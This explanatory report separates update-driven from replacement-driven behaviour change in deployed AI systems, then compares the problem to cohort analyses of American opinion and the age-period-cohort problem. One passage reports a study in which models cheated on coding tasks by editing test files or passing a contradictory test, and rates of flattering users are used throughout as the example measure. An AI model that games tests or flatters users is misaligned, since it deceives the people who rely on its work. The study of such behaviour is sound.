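# Separating replacement-driven from update-driven value change in deployed AI systems

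## Two ways the behaviour of AI systems in use can change

An AI system such as ChatGPT or Claude may flatter its users more this month than last, refuse fewer requests, or lean differently on a political question. A lasting shift of this kind in a measured tendency is a value change, and it can happen in two ways. In an update, the company that runs the system alters it but keeps it in service under the same name. In a replacement, use shifts from one model to another, so overall behaviour changes even if no individual model does. The two often overlap in time, and an observer cannot tell them apart from average behaviour alone.

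### What a deployed system consists of

A deployed AI system is built around a large language model, a program that produces text in response to text. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, determine how it responds to a given input. Users never interact with the model on its own. The provider adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, to the start of each conversation. Safety classifiers screen requests and answers and can block them. A router may choose which of several models replies, and other settings limit how long a model reasons before it replies. People use the system through a chat app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's software send requests to the model.

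In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes after release into three layers by where they occur. The model layer covers changes to the weights. The system layer covers changes to prompts, classifiers, routing, tools and reasoning budgets. The surface layer covers differences between the chatbot and the API.

OpenAI has made changes at several of these points without changing a model's name. Its *Model Release Notes* record that in October 2025 the company trained GPT-5 Instant to recognise distress more accurately, and that on 22 January 2026 it rewrote the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the default personality more conversational. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI also shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings and, by mistake, at a third called Extended. The Extended setting kept its label but gave users less thinking time until OpenAI restored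 it on 4 February.

Routing is harder to follow from outside. OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router between them, which OpenAI keeps training on signals such as users switching models. Smaller versions take over once a user reaches a usage limit. Fortune (2025) reported that many users took GPT-5 for a single model. Its behaviour could change because the router sent more questions to a different model, even if none of the models had changed. Safeguards can also redirect requests. Iacono (2026) notes in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that requests that triggered Claude Fable 5's safeguards could go to another model, Opus 4.8.

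How a person reaches a model matters for the same reason. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically revises the prompt in its Claude apps, and the revisions do not apply to its API. A researcher who tests Claude only through the API would miss them. Hosts can differ too. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service puts a content filter on OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not.

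### Names that stay put and names that move

A snapshot is one fixed, identifiable version of a model. An alias is a name that the provider can point at different snapshots over time. *LLM Code Smells* (2026), a catalogue of bad practice in software that calls language models, gives gpt-4o as an example of an alias and gpt-4o-2024-11-20 as an example of a snapshot. Providers re-point some aliases often. By Abraham and Bucknall's count, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, put ten documented releases behind the name deepseek-chat in nineteen months. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI re-pointed chat-latest in June, August and October 2026 to keep it consistent with ChatGPT.

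The format of a model name does not reliably show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for a dated snapshot, while claude-sonnet-4-6, which also has no date, is itself a snapshot. Specialists confuse the two as well. Abraham and Bucknall give claude-sonnet-4-6 as an example of an alias in one passage and treat the same generation of names as fixed in another.

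Even a true snapshot does not fix the whole system. Anthropic promises constant weights for each model ID but says that the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic (the step that picks each next piece of text from the model's probabilities) can change around them. If a previously stable ID starts to behave differently, the company says such an infrastructure change is the most likely cause. Some of these changes are meant only to increase speed. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for API customers and stated in its *Changelog* that the weights were unchanged. Other changes alter results. OpenAI recorded that in September it repaired a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna read images, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

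Abraham and Bucknall, who built a scorecard of providers' disclosure, call an update silent when it affects users and no public notice ties it to a named version and date. Researchers often add to the problem by recording too little about the system they tested. Iacono examined 40 empirical studies of generative AI that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026, and only seven gave a dated snapshot or an equally precise identifier. He chose the 40 for variety, so the figure is not an estimate for the whole field, but readers of the other 33 cannot be certain which system the researchers tested. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) is more careful. It sorts 129 models by whether the version was fixed, and leaves 23 names that could point to a changing model out of its comparisons between fixed models.

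Moving an alias to a new snapshot can count as either an update or a replacement. Suppose everyone uses one alias, and the provider moves it from a snapshot that flatters in 40% of answers to one that flatters in 20%. The 20-point fall is due to an update if systems are counted by name, but to a replacement if they are counted by snapshot. The definition of an update given above uses the name, since that is what users and developers choose, but anyone comparing two analyses should check that both count the same thing.

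Grouping models into release cohorts (models released in the same period) helps with comparisons over longer periods. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) compares cohorts by release year. Its unit is the individual deployable model, because scientists adopt particular releases rather than an abstract family such as "GPT".

### What a study of "values" measures

Researchers measure a model's values by counting how often it behaves in a certain way under certain conditions. These counts can't support claims about the model's inner experience, and they usually can't support claims about its motives.

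Ozer, Demir and Akbas (2026), in *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence*, measured how often 44 model versions cheated on programming tasks. Each version attempted the same 20 small tasks under three levels of pressure, for a total of 60 attempts. Every task had five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass all five. Software recorded cheating if the model changed the test file or if its final code passed the contradictory test. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of its attempts, and the next Claude version, Opus 5, cheated in one of its 60. The researchers state that they measured behaviour, not intent or any underlying trait such as self-control.

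A change in how behaviour is measured can alter the result as much as a change in the model. Ozer and colleagues also recorded whether a model told the user about the contradiction. A keyword search found disclosure in 19% of the reports that followed cheating. When one of the researchers read a sample of reports, the estimate rose to about 51%, with a margin from 38% to 65%. Had they used the keyword search one year and a human reader the next, the disclosure rate would have appeared to rise sharply even if no model had changed.

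### Splitting a change into two parts

Let s be a model's usage share, the fraction of all use that goes to it, and b the rate at which it shows some behaviour. The overall rate B is the sum over all models of share times rate:

B = Σ s·b

Between two dates both the shares and the rates can move. The change in B splits into two parts:

updates = Σ (mean share × change in rate)

replacement = Σ (mean rate × change in share)

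Each mean is the average of the model's values on the two dates. The parts add up exactly to the total change. With subscript 0 for the first date and 1 for the second, each model's parts sum to ½(s₀ + s₁)(b₁ − b₀) + ½(b₀ + b₁)(s₁ − s₀), which simplifies to s₁b₁ − s₀b₀, the change in that model's contribution to the total.

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer at the University of Chicago, published the method in 1955. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025) point out in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* that it needs only the shares and the rates, not records of individuals. That is convenient for AI, where providers hold the conversations and outsiders might at best obtain totals. Health researchers use the same formula. *Stillbirth rate trends across 25 European countries between 2010 and 2021* uses it to separate the effect of a changing mix of births, for instance by mothers' age, from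 changes in the stillbirth rate within each group.

An invented example has two models and one behaviour, flattery. Over some months, the old model's share of use falls from 80% to 30%, and an update lowers its flattery rate from 40% to 30%. The new model's share of use rises from 20% to 70%, and its flattery rate rises from 15% to 20%.

| | Share of use | Flattery rate | From updates (points) | From replacement (points) |
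|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 80% → 30% | 40% → 30% | −5.50 | −17.50 |
| New model | 20% → 70% | 15% → 20% | +2.25 | +8.75 |
| Overall | 100% → 100% | 35% → 23% | −3.25 | −8.75 |

The overall rate falls by 12 points. Replacement accounts for 8.75 of them, because half of all use moved from a model with a mean rate of 35% to one with a mean rate of 17.5%, and half of that 17.5-point gap is 8.75. Updates account for the other 3.25 points.

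The new model, which now handles most of the use, has become a third more prone to flattery, although the total shows steady improvement. The sum for updates doesn't show this either, because the old model's improvement outweighs it, so the lines for individual models need to be read as well as the totals. The new model's trend will matter more from now on. With 70% of use on that model, each further point of deterioration there adds 0.7 points to the overall rate, and there is little use left on the old model to move away and offset it.

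Kitagawa's method uses averaged weights, but other weights are possible. *Visualizing the Dynamics of Opinion Change* (Keskintürk, 2026) weights by the starting values and reports the remainder as a third part, the interaction. This version also handles groups that enter or leave between the two dates, as models do. On the numbers above, it gives −7 points for updates, −12.5 for replacement and +7.5 for the interaction. Kitagawa's method splits the interaction equally between updates and replacement. The two methods agree on the direction of both effects and on which is larger, but they give different sizes, so the arithmetic doesn't justify saying that replacement caused 8.75 points of the change.

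The arithmetic also does not show why people switched models. An update that users dislike may drive them to another model, and the formula would count the resulting change as replacement. A model's rate of flattery in real conversations can also fall without any update, if the users who leave are the ones whose conversations drew the most flattery. Giving the model the same fixed prompts on both dates avoids this error, but it measures behaviour on test prompts instead of in ordinary use.

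### Different moments, records and checks

An update reaches everyone who uses a system under a given name as soon as the provider has rolled it out. Replacement happens as users move to another system, which can be gradual unless the provider forces the move. On 11 March 2026, for example, OpenAI withdrew its GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT and continued existing conversations on newer models, according to its announcement that day.

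Replacements also leave better records than updates. A new model has a new name, and providers often announce the shutdown of an old one well in advance. For the image model gpt-image-1.5, OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the date of the warning (2 June 2026), the date of shutdown (1 December) and the recommended successor. An update may leave only one dated line in the release notes, or no record at all.

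Researchers can check a replacement by testing the old and new models side by side while both still run. Ozer and colleagues did this in November 2026 with 37 of their 44 versions, interleaving the runs so that each task reached all 37 at about the same time, and reused October results for the other seven. This design can show differences between models but not changes within one, since each version was tested in only one period. To detect an update, researchers need to test the same model name repeatedly and keep the earlier answers, because people outside the company may no longer have access to the earlier state of the system. Providers can also monitor live use. OpenAI says that in June 2025 it withdrew a new snapshot of its o4-mini model within a week, after automated monitoring detected a rise in content flags.

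### The parallel with public opinion

Sociologists faced this problem long before AI companies did. Average opinion in a country can shift because people change their minds, or because older generations die and younger ones with other views take their place. The first process, measured among people born in the same years, is called intracohort change and corresponds to an update. The second is called cohort replacement. Keskintürk applies his three-part split to American support for laws against interracial marriage, which fell from about 37% in the early 1970s to about 12% in the late 1990s. From the early to the late 1970s, support dropped by 4.5 points, of which 1.8 came from the changing mix of cohorts and 2.4 from change within them. Over the next five years it dropped by almost the same amount, 4.7 points, but the changing mix accounted for 4.5 of them. Others have made such splits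 by regression, for example with American opinion on same-sex relationships. Ozer and colleagues compare successive versions of a model to birth cohorts from one lineage, but note that a version does not grow older as a person does. Generations also take decades to replace one another, while a company can retire a model within hours.

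## American opinion on same-sex relationships, 1973 to 2018

The share of American adults who said that sexual relations between two adults of the same sex were "not wrong at all" rose from 11.8% in 1973 to 58.3% in 2018. The rise could have come from cohort replacement, from change within cohorts, or from both. Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, estimated how much each contributed and found that the balance changed completely during the period.

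### Repeated samples and Firebaugh's method

The General Social Survey (GSS) has asked American adults many of the same questions since 1972. Interviewers spoke to about 1,500 people in most years before 1994, and to about 3,000 every second year from then on. Kranjac and Wagmiller used 39,772 GSS responses. The question on same-sex relations offers four answers, from "always wrong" to "not wrong at all", and they counted only the last as acceptance.

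Each survey draws a new sample, so researchers can't follow individuals through the data, but they can follow birth cohorts. For example, the 1990 and 2010 surveys sampled different people born in 1950, but both groups represent the same cohort.

To split the change in the average, Kranjac and Wagmiller used a method called linear decomposition, which they take from the sociologist Glenn Firebaugh. It starts with a regression on everyone's answers:

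acceptance = a + b × survey year + c × birth year

The slope b is the yearly change in acceptance among people born in the same year. The slope c is the difference between people born one year apart who answer in the same survey. Averaging the equation over everyone in a survey gives the average acceptance, with the mean birth year in place of each person's own. Subtracting the first survey from the last then gives:

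change in average ≈ b × years elapsed + c × change in mean birth year

The first product is intracohort change and the second is cohort replacement.

For 2002 to 2018, b was 0.0131, or 1.31 percentage points a year, which gives 21.0 points of change within cohorts over 16 years. The slope c was 0.0056, so a person born ten years later than another was 5.6 points more likely to accept same-sex relations. The published results imply that the mean birth year rose by about 14.6 years, slightly less than 16 because the adult population was ageing. Multiplying 0.0056 by 14.6 gives 8.2 points from cohort replacement.

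The two parts add up to 29.2 points, but acceptance rose by 26.6. Firebaugh's method leaves this gap because its slopes describe straight lines through all the surveys in a period, while the observed change depends only on the first and last surveys. Kitagawa's method, described above, leaves no gap, but Firebaugh's has the advantage of using each person's exact birth year instead of sorting people into groups. Firebaugh's method can't isolate the effect of growing older, because age is always the survey year minus the birth year.

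### From cancelling out to pulling together

Kranjac and Wagmiller divided the 45 years at 1991 and 2002. The table gives their results in percentage points. The last column shows the difference between the sum of the two parts and the observed change.

| Period | Change in acceptance | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 | +3.3 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 | +2.4 |
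| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 | −2.6 |
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 | +2.4 |

The article's text gives the total rise as 37.0 points, but this looks like a mistake. The table's figure of 47.0 matches both the yearly percentages and the sum of the three periods.

Average American opinion on same-sex relationships changed little from 1973 to 1991 because two changes offset each other. More accepting generations were replacing less accepting ones, while people already in the adult population were becoming less accepting.

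Change within cohorts then reversed direction. It contributed about twice as much as replacement from 1991 to 2002, a period of open conflict over gay rights, and two and a half times as much from 2002 to 2018. Massachusetts became the first state to legalise same-sex marriage early in that last period, and the Supreme Court extended it to every state in 2015. The crossover can only be dated to roughly the 1990s, because Kranjac and Wagmiller chose the dividing years themselves and call any such choice arbitrary.

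The periods differ in length, so yearly rates are easier to compare. Change within cohorts went from −0.26 points a year to +0.87 and then +1.31, while replacement went from +0.27 to +0.45 and then +0.51. Replacement did not accelerate when Kranjac and Wagmiller repeated the analysis with logistic regression, which measures change in log-odds instead of points. It contributed about 0.025 a year in the first two periods and 0.023 in the third. Firebaugh (1992), in *Where does social change come from*, found a similar contrast in American attitudes to gender roles between 1972 and 1988. Replacement pushed opinion steadily in one direction, while the contribution of individual change was erratic from survey to survey.

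Other analytic choices change the split, but change within cohorts remains the larger share. When Kranjac and Wagmiller kept all four answers as a scale, the share of the 45-year change that came from within cohorts fell from 57.9% to 52.4%, and the share from replacement rose from 37.0% to 44.6%. When they controlled for changes in the population's education, religious attendance, political views and other characteristics, the estimate for change within cohorts barely moved, but the estimate for replacement fell by 46%. Much of the difference in opinion between generations is therefore associated with other differences between them, such as how long they spent in education and how often they go to church.

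Kranjac and Wagmiller suggest three reasons people changed their minds: public debate moved from religious morality to civil rights, more gay people came out, and states began to legalise same-sex unions. The timing fits all three, but a decomposition can't show which of them were responsible.

### How unusual the case is

American attitudes toward same-sex relationships have changed more than most other American attitudes. Hout (2022), in *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, analysed 283 GSS variables, covering every suitable question that interviewers had asked at least four times over at least twenty years. All changed significantly, either between cohorts or within them. Views on gay marriage ranked fifth for total change, and views on same-sex relations ranked eighth.

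Hout uses two terms from James A. Davis, the founder of the GSS, who called differences between cohorts the social "climate" and changes within cohorts the "weather". Both turned more liberal. The most recent cohorts were more liberal than the oldest on 62% of the opinion questions and more conservative on 5%. Within cohorts, opinion became more liberal on 51% of the questions and more conservative on 11%. The remaining questions either showed no trend or had no political lean. Differences between cohorts were larger than changes within them for 195 of the 283 variables (69%).

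Attitudes to premarital sex are a good example of that majority. In the early 1970s, 62% of people born before 1915 thought it always wrong, while 51% of those born around 1954 thought it not wrong at all. Hout found no significant change within cohorts afterwards, so opinion moved because the older group died.

On same-sex relations, Hout's measure is also slightly higher for cohort (0.20) than for survey year (0.15), whereas Kranjac and Wagmiller found that change within cohorts contributed more than cohort replacement. These results don't conflict. Kranjac and Wagmiller divided the change in average opinion between those two sources, while Hout measured how well birth cohort and survey year each account for differences between individual respondents. Cohort accounts for more of these differences because respondents' birth years vary far more than the survey dates.

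The slopes from the worked example show how much this matters. Suppose that respondents' birth years have a standard deviation of 17 years, which is plausible for adults. The dates of the nine surveys from 2002 to 2018 have a standard deviation of about 5.2 years. A difference of one standard deviation in birth year then corresponds to a 9.5-point difference in acceptance (17 × 0.56), and a difference of one standard deviation in survey date corresponds to 6.8 points (5.2 × 1.31). Explained variance depends on the squares of these numbers, so birth year explains about twice as much variance as survey date. Yet change within cohorts moved the average by 21.0 points, while cohort replacement moved it by only 8.2. A claim that cohorts "matter more" is therefore unclear unless it specifies whether it refers to explained variance or to change in the average.

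The same caution applies to Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*. They fitted two models to each of 56 World Values Survey questions, asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. The first model predicts a person's answer from birth cohort alone, and the second also lets each cohort's answers change linearly over time. Their measure, τ (tau), is the variance explained by the first model divided by the variance explained by the second. In their invented examples, τ is 0.98 when no cohort changes its views, 0.72 when cohorts differ and also change, and 0.07 when cohorts start out alike and all change together. For American views on whether homosexuality is justifiable, τ is about 0.67, which is consistent with substantial change within cohorts.

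Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey asked 802 people in the same countries how hard most people in their country would find it to discuss each question. A topic that was one standard deviation harder to discuss had a τ about 0.15 higher, meaning that more of its explained variation came from differences between cohorts. They describe this effect as not large. They suggest that people may hold such views more deeply, or may rarely hear what others think and so have little reason to reconsider, but they can't distinguish these explanations with their data. They also measured difficulty only once, after the opinion surveys, so they would have missed a topic that people avoided in 1990 but discussed freely thirty years later.

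### Settled dispositions or active updating

These measurements bear on a dispute about how adults hold opinions. According to the settled dispositions view, people form a lasting outlook when young, and later events change their answers only temporarily. The active updating view is that people keep revising their opinions throughout life, and each revision becomes the starting point for the next.

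Repeated samples are a weak test of whether individuals changed their views, because they show only a cohort's average. If equal numbers of people born in 1950 moved in opposite directions, the average would stay the same. The average can also shift when nobody changes, such as when the cohort's less tolerant members die sooner or immigrants with different views join it. A panel, in which researchers interview the same people several times, avoids both problems.

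Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three GSS panels from between 2006 and 2014. Each panel interviewed its members three times over four years. Kiley and Vaisey wrote the two views as equations for a person's answer y at interview t:

active updating: y(t) = y(t−1) + v(t)

settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

Here U is a person's fixed baseline and v(t) is whatever influences the person at the time. That influence carries over into later answers under active updating, but under settled dispositions it disappears and the person returns to the baseline.

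Someone who answers differently in two interviews could fit either equation, which is why the third interview is essential. If people update, the second answer should predict the third better than the first answer does. If they return to a baseline, both earlier answers should predict it equally well. Kiley and Vaisey therefore estimated:

expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

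The weight φ (phi) is 0.5 when dispositions are settled and rises towards 1 as people update. The coefficient β (beta) measures how consistently people answer.

One example is a question on whether a woman should be able to get a legal abortion after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered it all three times, 257 changed their answer between the first and second interviews. If all of these changes had been temporary or mistaken, about half of these people (129) would have repeated their new answer at the third interview, but 147 did. The excess of 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, is the evidence of lasting change. Even so, this question had a φ of 0.62, higher than that of three quarters of the items.

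Kiley and Vaisey repeated the analysis for 183 attitudes and behaviours. They found no evidence of updating for 75 of them, about 40%. For most items, fewer than 1% of people made a lasting change, and no item exceeded 5%. Some of the updating was concentrated among the young. For instance, people's identification as liberal or conservative showed no sign of updating after the age of 30.

Gay rights were an exception, as all six items on the subject showed updating. The questions on gay marriage and on civil liberties for gay people had the highest φ in their categories. Kiley and Vaisey had expected this because leading politicians changed their positions on gay marriage during those years. The panels therefore support Kranjac and Wagmiller's conclusion that many people changed their minds on this subject, but suggest that such change is rare on most others.

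The method misses change when everyone moves in the same direction by the same amount, because the constant α absorbs the shift and φ does not reflect it. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this serious limitation. It may have affected their results on legalising marijuana, where they found only weak updating and attributed the recent change mainly to cohort replacement. But in Hout's data, support rose from 17% in 1987 to 67% in 2018, with large changes within cohorts as well as between them. Measurement error also pushes φ towards 0.5, so the panels probably understate how much people update.

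A rate of change that looks negligible over four years can also produce a large shift within cohorts over a lifetime. If 1% of adults made a lasting change every two years, all in the same direction, the average could move by as much as 20 points in 40 years, even though adults would look very stable from one interview to the next.

### The evidence that older adults change

*Population Aging, Intracohort Aging, and Sociopolitical Attitudes* (Danigelis, Hardy and Cutler, 2007) uses 25 GSS surveys from 1972 to 2004 to compare attitude change within cohorts at ages 18 to 39 with change at 60 and over. The survey questions concerned historically subordinate groups, civil liberties and privacy. Both age groups changed significantly, usually towards greater tolerance, and the older group often changed more. This is evidence against the view that dispositions settle early and for good, which predicts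 that the oldest cohorts would change least.

*Old Dogs, New Opinions* (Conner, 2008) describes data covering 46,510 people. It reports that on some questions, such as free speech for unpopular groups, older people became more tolerant while younger people became less so. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Granny Goes Left* (2008), people over 60 were nearly three times as likely as those under 40 to have stopped blaming individual failings for the disadvantage so many black Americans faced.

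Starting points may explain part of the difference. In Live Science's *Busting Myth, People Turn More Liberal With Age*, Danigelis says of race relations that the older group "had further to go". A cohort in which most people already hold the tolerant view has little room to become more tolerant. The older cohorts' faster change is therefore weak evidence that age makes people more open to persuasion, but good evidence that their opinions can change.

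These findings come from repeated samples, so they track cohort averages rather than individuals. If more tolerant people tend to live longer, a cohort will grow more tolerant even if none of its members changes, which is a particular concern after age 60. Still, selective death is unlikely to explain the changes in opinion on same-sex relations after 1991, which were fast and followed nearly two decades of movement in the opposite direction.

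Overall, the evidence suggests that most opinions reflect settled dispositions over a few years, with exceptions when an issue dominates public life. Vaisey takes roughly this position in his 2023 slides, *Cohorts and Cultural Change*, writing that most, but not all, contemporary cultural change comes from cohort replacement. The panels can't establish this claim about replacement for the whole period since 1972 because they cover only eight years and miss any shift that everyone shares.

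### What carries over to AI

Turnover alone can change an average among AI models, as it largely did for American opinion on premarital sex. A flat average can also conceal opposing trends, as it did before 1991. If newer models flatter less but updates make every model flatter more, the overall rate of flattery may stay the same until one trend stops.

Testing one model name repeatedly is equivalent to running a panel survey, and it also requires a third measurement. In his work on longer panels, Vaisey counts a change as real if a person crosses the midpoint of a scale and does not cross back, and he calls repeated crossing vacillation. A similar rule would keep a tester from reporting a value change after one unusual week.

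Of all 183 items, Kiley and Vaisey found the most updating in people's confidence in the executive branch of the federal government. In the 2008–2012 panel, φ was 0.95, and in the next panel it was 0.57. Barack Obama succeeded George W. Bush between the first two interviews of the earlier panel, so the question kept its wording while the administration it referred to changed. The same thing happens when a provider re-points an alias.

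The values of deployed AI systems can change faster than American opinion did. Even in the fastest period, acceptance of same-sex relations rose within cohorts by only 1.3 points a year, and no single decision could have changed everyone's opinions overnight, as an update can change a model's values.

Firebaugh's straight lines suit gradual change but can badly misjudge a jump. Suppose researchers test a model at short, regular intervals, and one update raises its rate of flattery by 20 points exactly halfway through the testing period. A straight line through the results would show a rise of about 30 points. If the update came when only a twentieth of the period remained, the line would show a rise of less than 6. Kiley and Vaisey's φ would do no better, because their method misses an update that shifts every answer by the same amount. For AI, it is safer to compare average behaviour just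 before and just after each known update, and to search the remaining results for sudden breaks.

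## Social trust in the United States and the age-period-cohort problem

Americans trust one another less than they did in the early 1970s. The General Social Survey (GSS) has long included a question on whether most people can be trusted or whether "you can't be too careful in dealing with people". *Dissecting the Lexis Table* (Fosse, 2023) analyses 41,126 answers from 1972 to 2018. The decline could reflect people becoming warier as they grow older (an age effect), events making everyone warier at the same time (a period effect), or people born later being warier throughout their lives (a cohort effect). No survey can fully separate these explanations, however many people it covers. The same problem arises in explaining why AI models tested on different dates behave differently.

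### Why the three slopes cannot be told apart

A person's age is the survey date minus the date of birth, so any two of the three determine the third. Suppose each has a straight-line effect:

trust = μ + α × age + π × date + γ × birth year

Adding 0.1 to π and subtracting 0.1 from both α and γ raises every prediction by 0.1 × date and lowers it by 0.1 × (age + birth year). These changes cancel because age plus birth year equals the date. The same is true with any other number in place of 0.1, so infinitely many sets of slopes fit the data equally well.

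The next table shows two explanations applied to four scores from a grid that Fosse simulated. In explanation A, scores rise by 0.08 with each year of age and by 0.10 with each later year of birth, and calendar year has no effect. In explanation B, scores fall by 0.02 with each year of age and rise by 0.10 with each calendar year, and birth year has no effect.

| Born | Age | Date | Score | Change from first row | Explanation A | Explanation B |
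|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 30 | 1970 | −1.10 | | | |
| 1940 | 35 | 1975 | −0.70 | +0.40 | 5 × 0.08 | 5 × 0.10 − 5 × 0.02 |
| 1945 | 30 | 1975 | −0.60 | +0.50 | 5 × 0.10 | 5 × 0.10 |
| 1935 | 35 | 1970 | −1.20 | −0.10 | 5 × 0.08 − 5 × 0.10 | −5 × 0.02 |

Both explanations fit every row exactly, even though growing older raises the score in one and lowers it in the other. A larger sample would not show which is correct, because both would also predict the same score for every new row.

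### What the trust data can establish

The data do determine some combinations of the slopes. A generation's age and the date advance together, so its trend over time is α + π. Among people of the same age at successive dates, birth year and the date advance together, so the trend is π + γ.

For trust, Fosse estimates α + π at −0.192 and π + γ at −0.677, both in log-odds. When Fosse converts these linear trends into probabilities, the estimated chance of trusting others among people born around 1912 falls from 36% at ages 58 to 62 to 34% at 83 and over. Among people aged 38 to 42, it falls from 40% in the early 1970s to 26% in the late 2010s.

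These two sums leave room for very different accounts of the decline. Setting each slope to zero in turn gives three of them:

| Assumption | Age slope | Period slope | Cohort slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generations do not differ | +0.485 | −0.677 | 0 |
| Ageing has no effect | 0 | −0.192 | −0.485 |
| The date has no effect | −0.192 | 0 | −0.677 |

In the first account, people become more trusting as they age, but changing conditions make everyone less trusting over time. In the last, people become less trusting as they age, and each generation starts out less trusting than the one before. The data cannot show which of these is correct, but they rule out some accounts. Ageing alone cannot explain the decline, because 40-year-olds in 2015 were less trusting than 40-year-olds in 1970, so at least one of the period and cohort slopes must be negative.

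Researchers can also estimate departures from a straight line. If trust peaks at a certain age, the peak appears at that age in every survey, and straight-line trends in date and birth year cannot produce it. Fosse found that trust within a generation tends to rise in early adulthood, peak in middle age and then decline. Between generations, it fluctuated without a clear trend and then dropped steeply among people born after the Second World War. The estimate of this downward bend is reliable, but the slope on either side of it still mixes cohort and period effects.

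A single survey cannot separate the effects of age and cohort, because comparing age groups within it measures only α − γ, the age slope minus the cohort slope. In Fosse's model, trust in 2005 to 2009 is 22% among people aged 18 to 22 and 42% among those aged 58 to 62. This gap does not show that people become more trusting as they age, since the linear trend within generations is slightly downward. Firebaugh's decomposition, used above for opinion on same-sex relationships, takes its cohort slope from this kind of comparison, so the change attributed to cohort replacement can include some effect of ageing.

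Fosse recommends reporting the trends within and between generations without dividing them further, an approach he traces to a 1965 essay by the demographer Norman Ryder. He calls the trend within generations life-cycle change and the trend between them social change. The term "life-cycle change" is misleading because it would include the effect of a scandal that made people of every age less trusting.

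### Attempts to separate them anyway

The sociologists Yang Yang and Kenneth Land proposed a hierarchical model, which others have applied to happiness, voting and social trust. It estimates age effects in the ordinary way but treats period and cohort effects as random, drawn from bell curves centred on zero. Statistical software gives an error or drops a term when fitting the ordinary model of age, period and cohort, but it runs the hierarchical version without an error and returns one set of estimates.

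Luo and Hodges (2019), in *Constraints in Random Effects Age-Period-Cohort Models*, showed where that single answer comes from. The software balances fit to the data against a penalty that grows with the size of the random effects. Infinitely many sets of slopes fit equally well, so the penalty alone determines which set is chosen. They proved that if cohort is the only random effect, its estimated straight-line trend is zero whatever the true trend is. If period and cohort are both random, the answer depends on how strongly each departs from a straight line, which is no guide to the slopes.

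If the model were applied to trust with cohort as the only random effect, it would produce something close to the first row of the table above. The result would seem to show that generations do not differ in trend, but that is an assumption built into the model.

Luo and Hodges demonstrated the problem on GSS data from 1974 to 2014. They fitted six versions of the model to 54,674 answers about happiness, changing only which effects were random. When cohort effects were random, the model showed Americans becoming less happy in the most recent decade and barely any difference between generations. When cohort effects were fixed, it showed no change in happiness over forty years, but younger generations were less happy than older ones. The estimates for political views were just as unstable. One version showed conservatism growing substantially over the period and changing little with age, while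 another showed people becoming more conservative as they grew older.

The same two researchers, Luo and Hodges, propose a different definition of a cohort effect in *The Age-Period-Cohort-Interaction Model for Describing and Investigating Inter-Cohort Deviations* (2019). They also start from Ryder's essay, but they conclude from it that cohorts differ only when the same events affect people of different ages differently. A recession that reduced trust equally at every age would have only a period effect. If it lastingly reduced trust more among the young, it would set their cohort apart. Their model estimates the general age and period patterns, then measures how far each cohort deviates from them. It has a unique solution and can show whether a cohort's deviation grows or fades over a lifetime.

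This definition excludes steady change from one cohort to the next. If each generation is a little less trusting than the last, the result is arithmetically identical to a decline over time combined with a rise with age. The interaction model assigns the whole trend to age and period and shows no cohort effect. Luo and Hodges accept that their model appears to favour age and period, and defend the choice on theoretical grounds. It would be a bad choice for AI models, because if every new release flattered users two points less than the previous one, testers would want to call that a difference between releases, but the interaction model would not show it as one.

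Fosse and the sociologist Christopher Winship suggest stating assumptions openly and calculating the range of answers they allow. One could assume that growing older does not in itself reduce trust, and that later generations are not inherently more trusting than earlier ones. Since α + π is −0.192, the first assumption means that π is at most −0.192. Since π + γ is −0.677, the second means that π is at least −0.677. The period slope therefore lies between −0.677 and −0.192, the age slope between 0 and +0.485, and the cohort slope between −0.485 and 0. On these assumptions, something about the times reduced trust. Rejecting the first assumption removes the upper limit on π, and rejecting the second removes the lower limit. Of the three methods, this one makes its assumptions the most explicit, but its conclusions still depend on whether they are correct.

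### Bounds at work: internet use in China

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Digital exclusion among middle-aged and older adults in China*, applied both the hierarchical model and bounds to data from three national surveys between 2010 and 2022. Each survey had between 50,721 and 85,469 observations of people aged 45 and over. They counted people who did not use the internet as digitally excluded, which covered 69% to 87% of observations, depending on the survey.

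In Zhang and Ma's hierarchical model, exclusion rose with age and fell over time, while differences between cohorts followed no consistent pattern. Because cohort was the only random effect, the model was bound to pull any linear cohort trend towards zero. Zhang and Ma knew of this criticism and, as a check, calculated bounds for two of the surveys, assuming that exclusion rises with age, falls over time and is lower in later cohorts. The bounds showed exclusion rising with age and falling over time, with later cohorts better off, especially those born after 1960.

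Zhang and Ma conclude that the bounds support their findings on age and period. This overstates the support for the direction of the trends, because they had ruled out the opposite directions before calculating the bounds. The data could have contradicted them in one respect, since the period and cohort slopes could not both have been negative if people of a given age had become more excluded from one survey to the next. That is a fairly weak test in a country where internet use was spreading rapidly.

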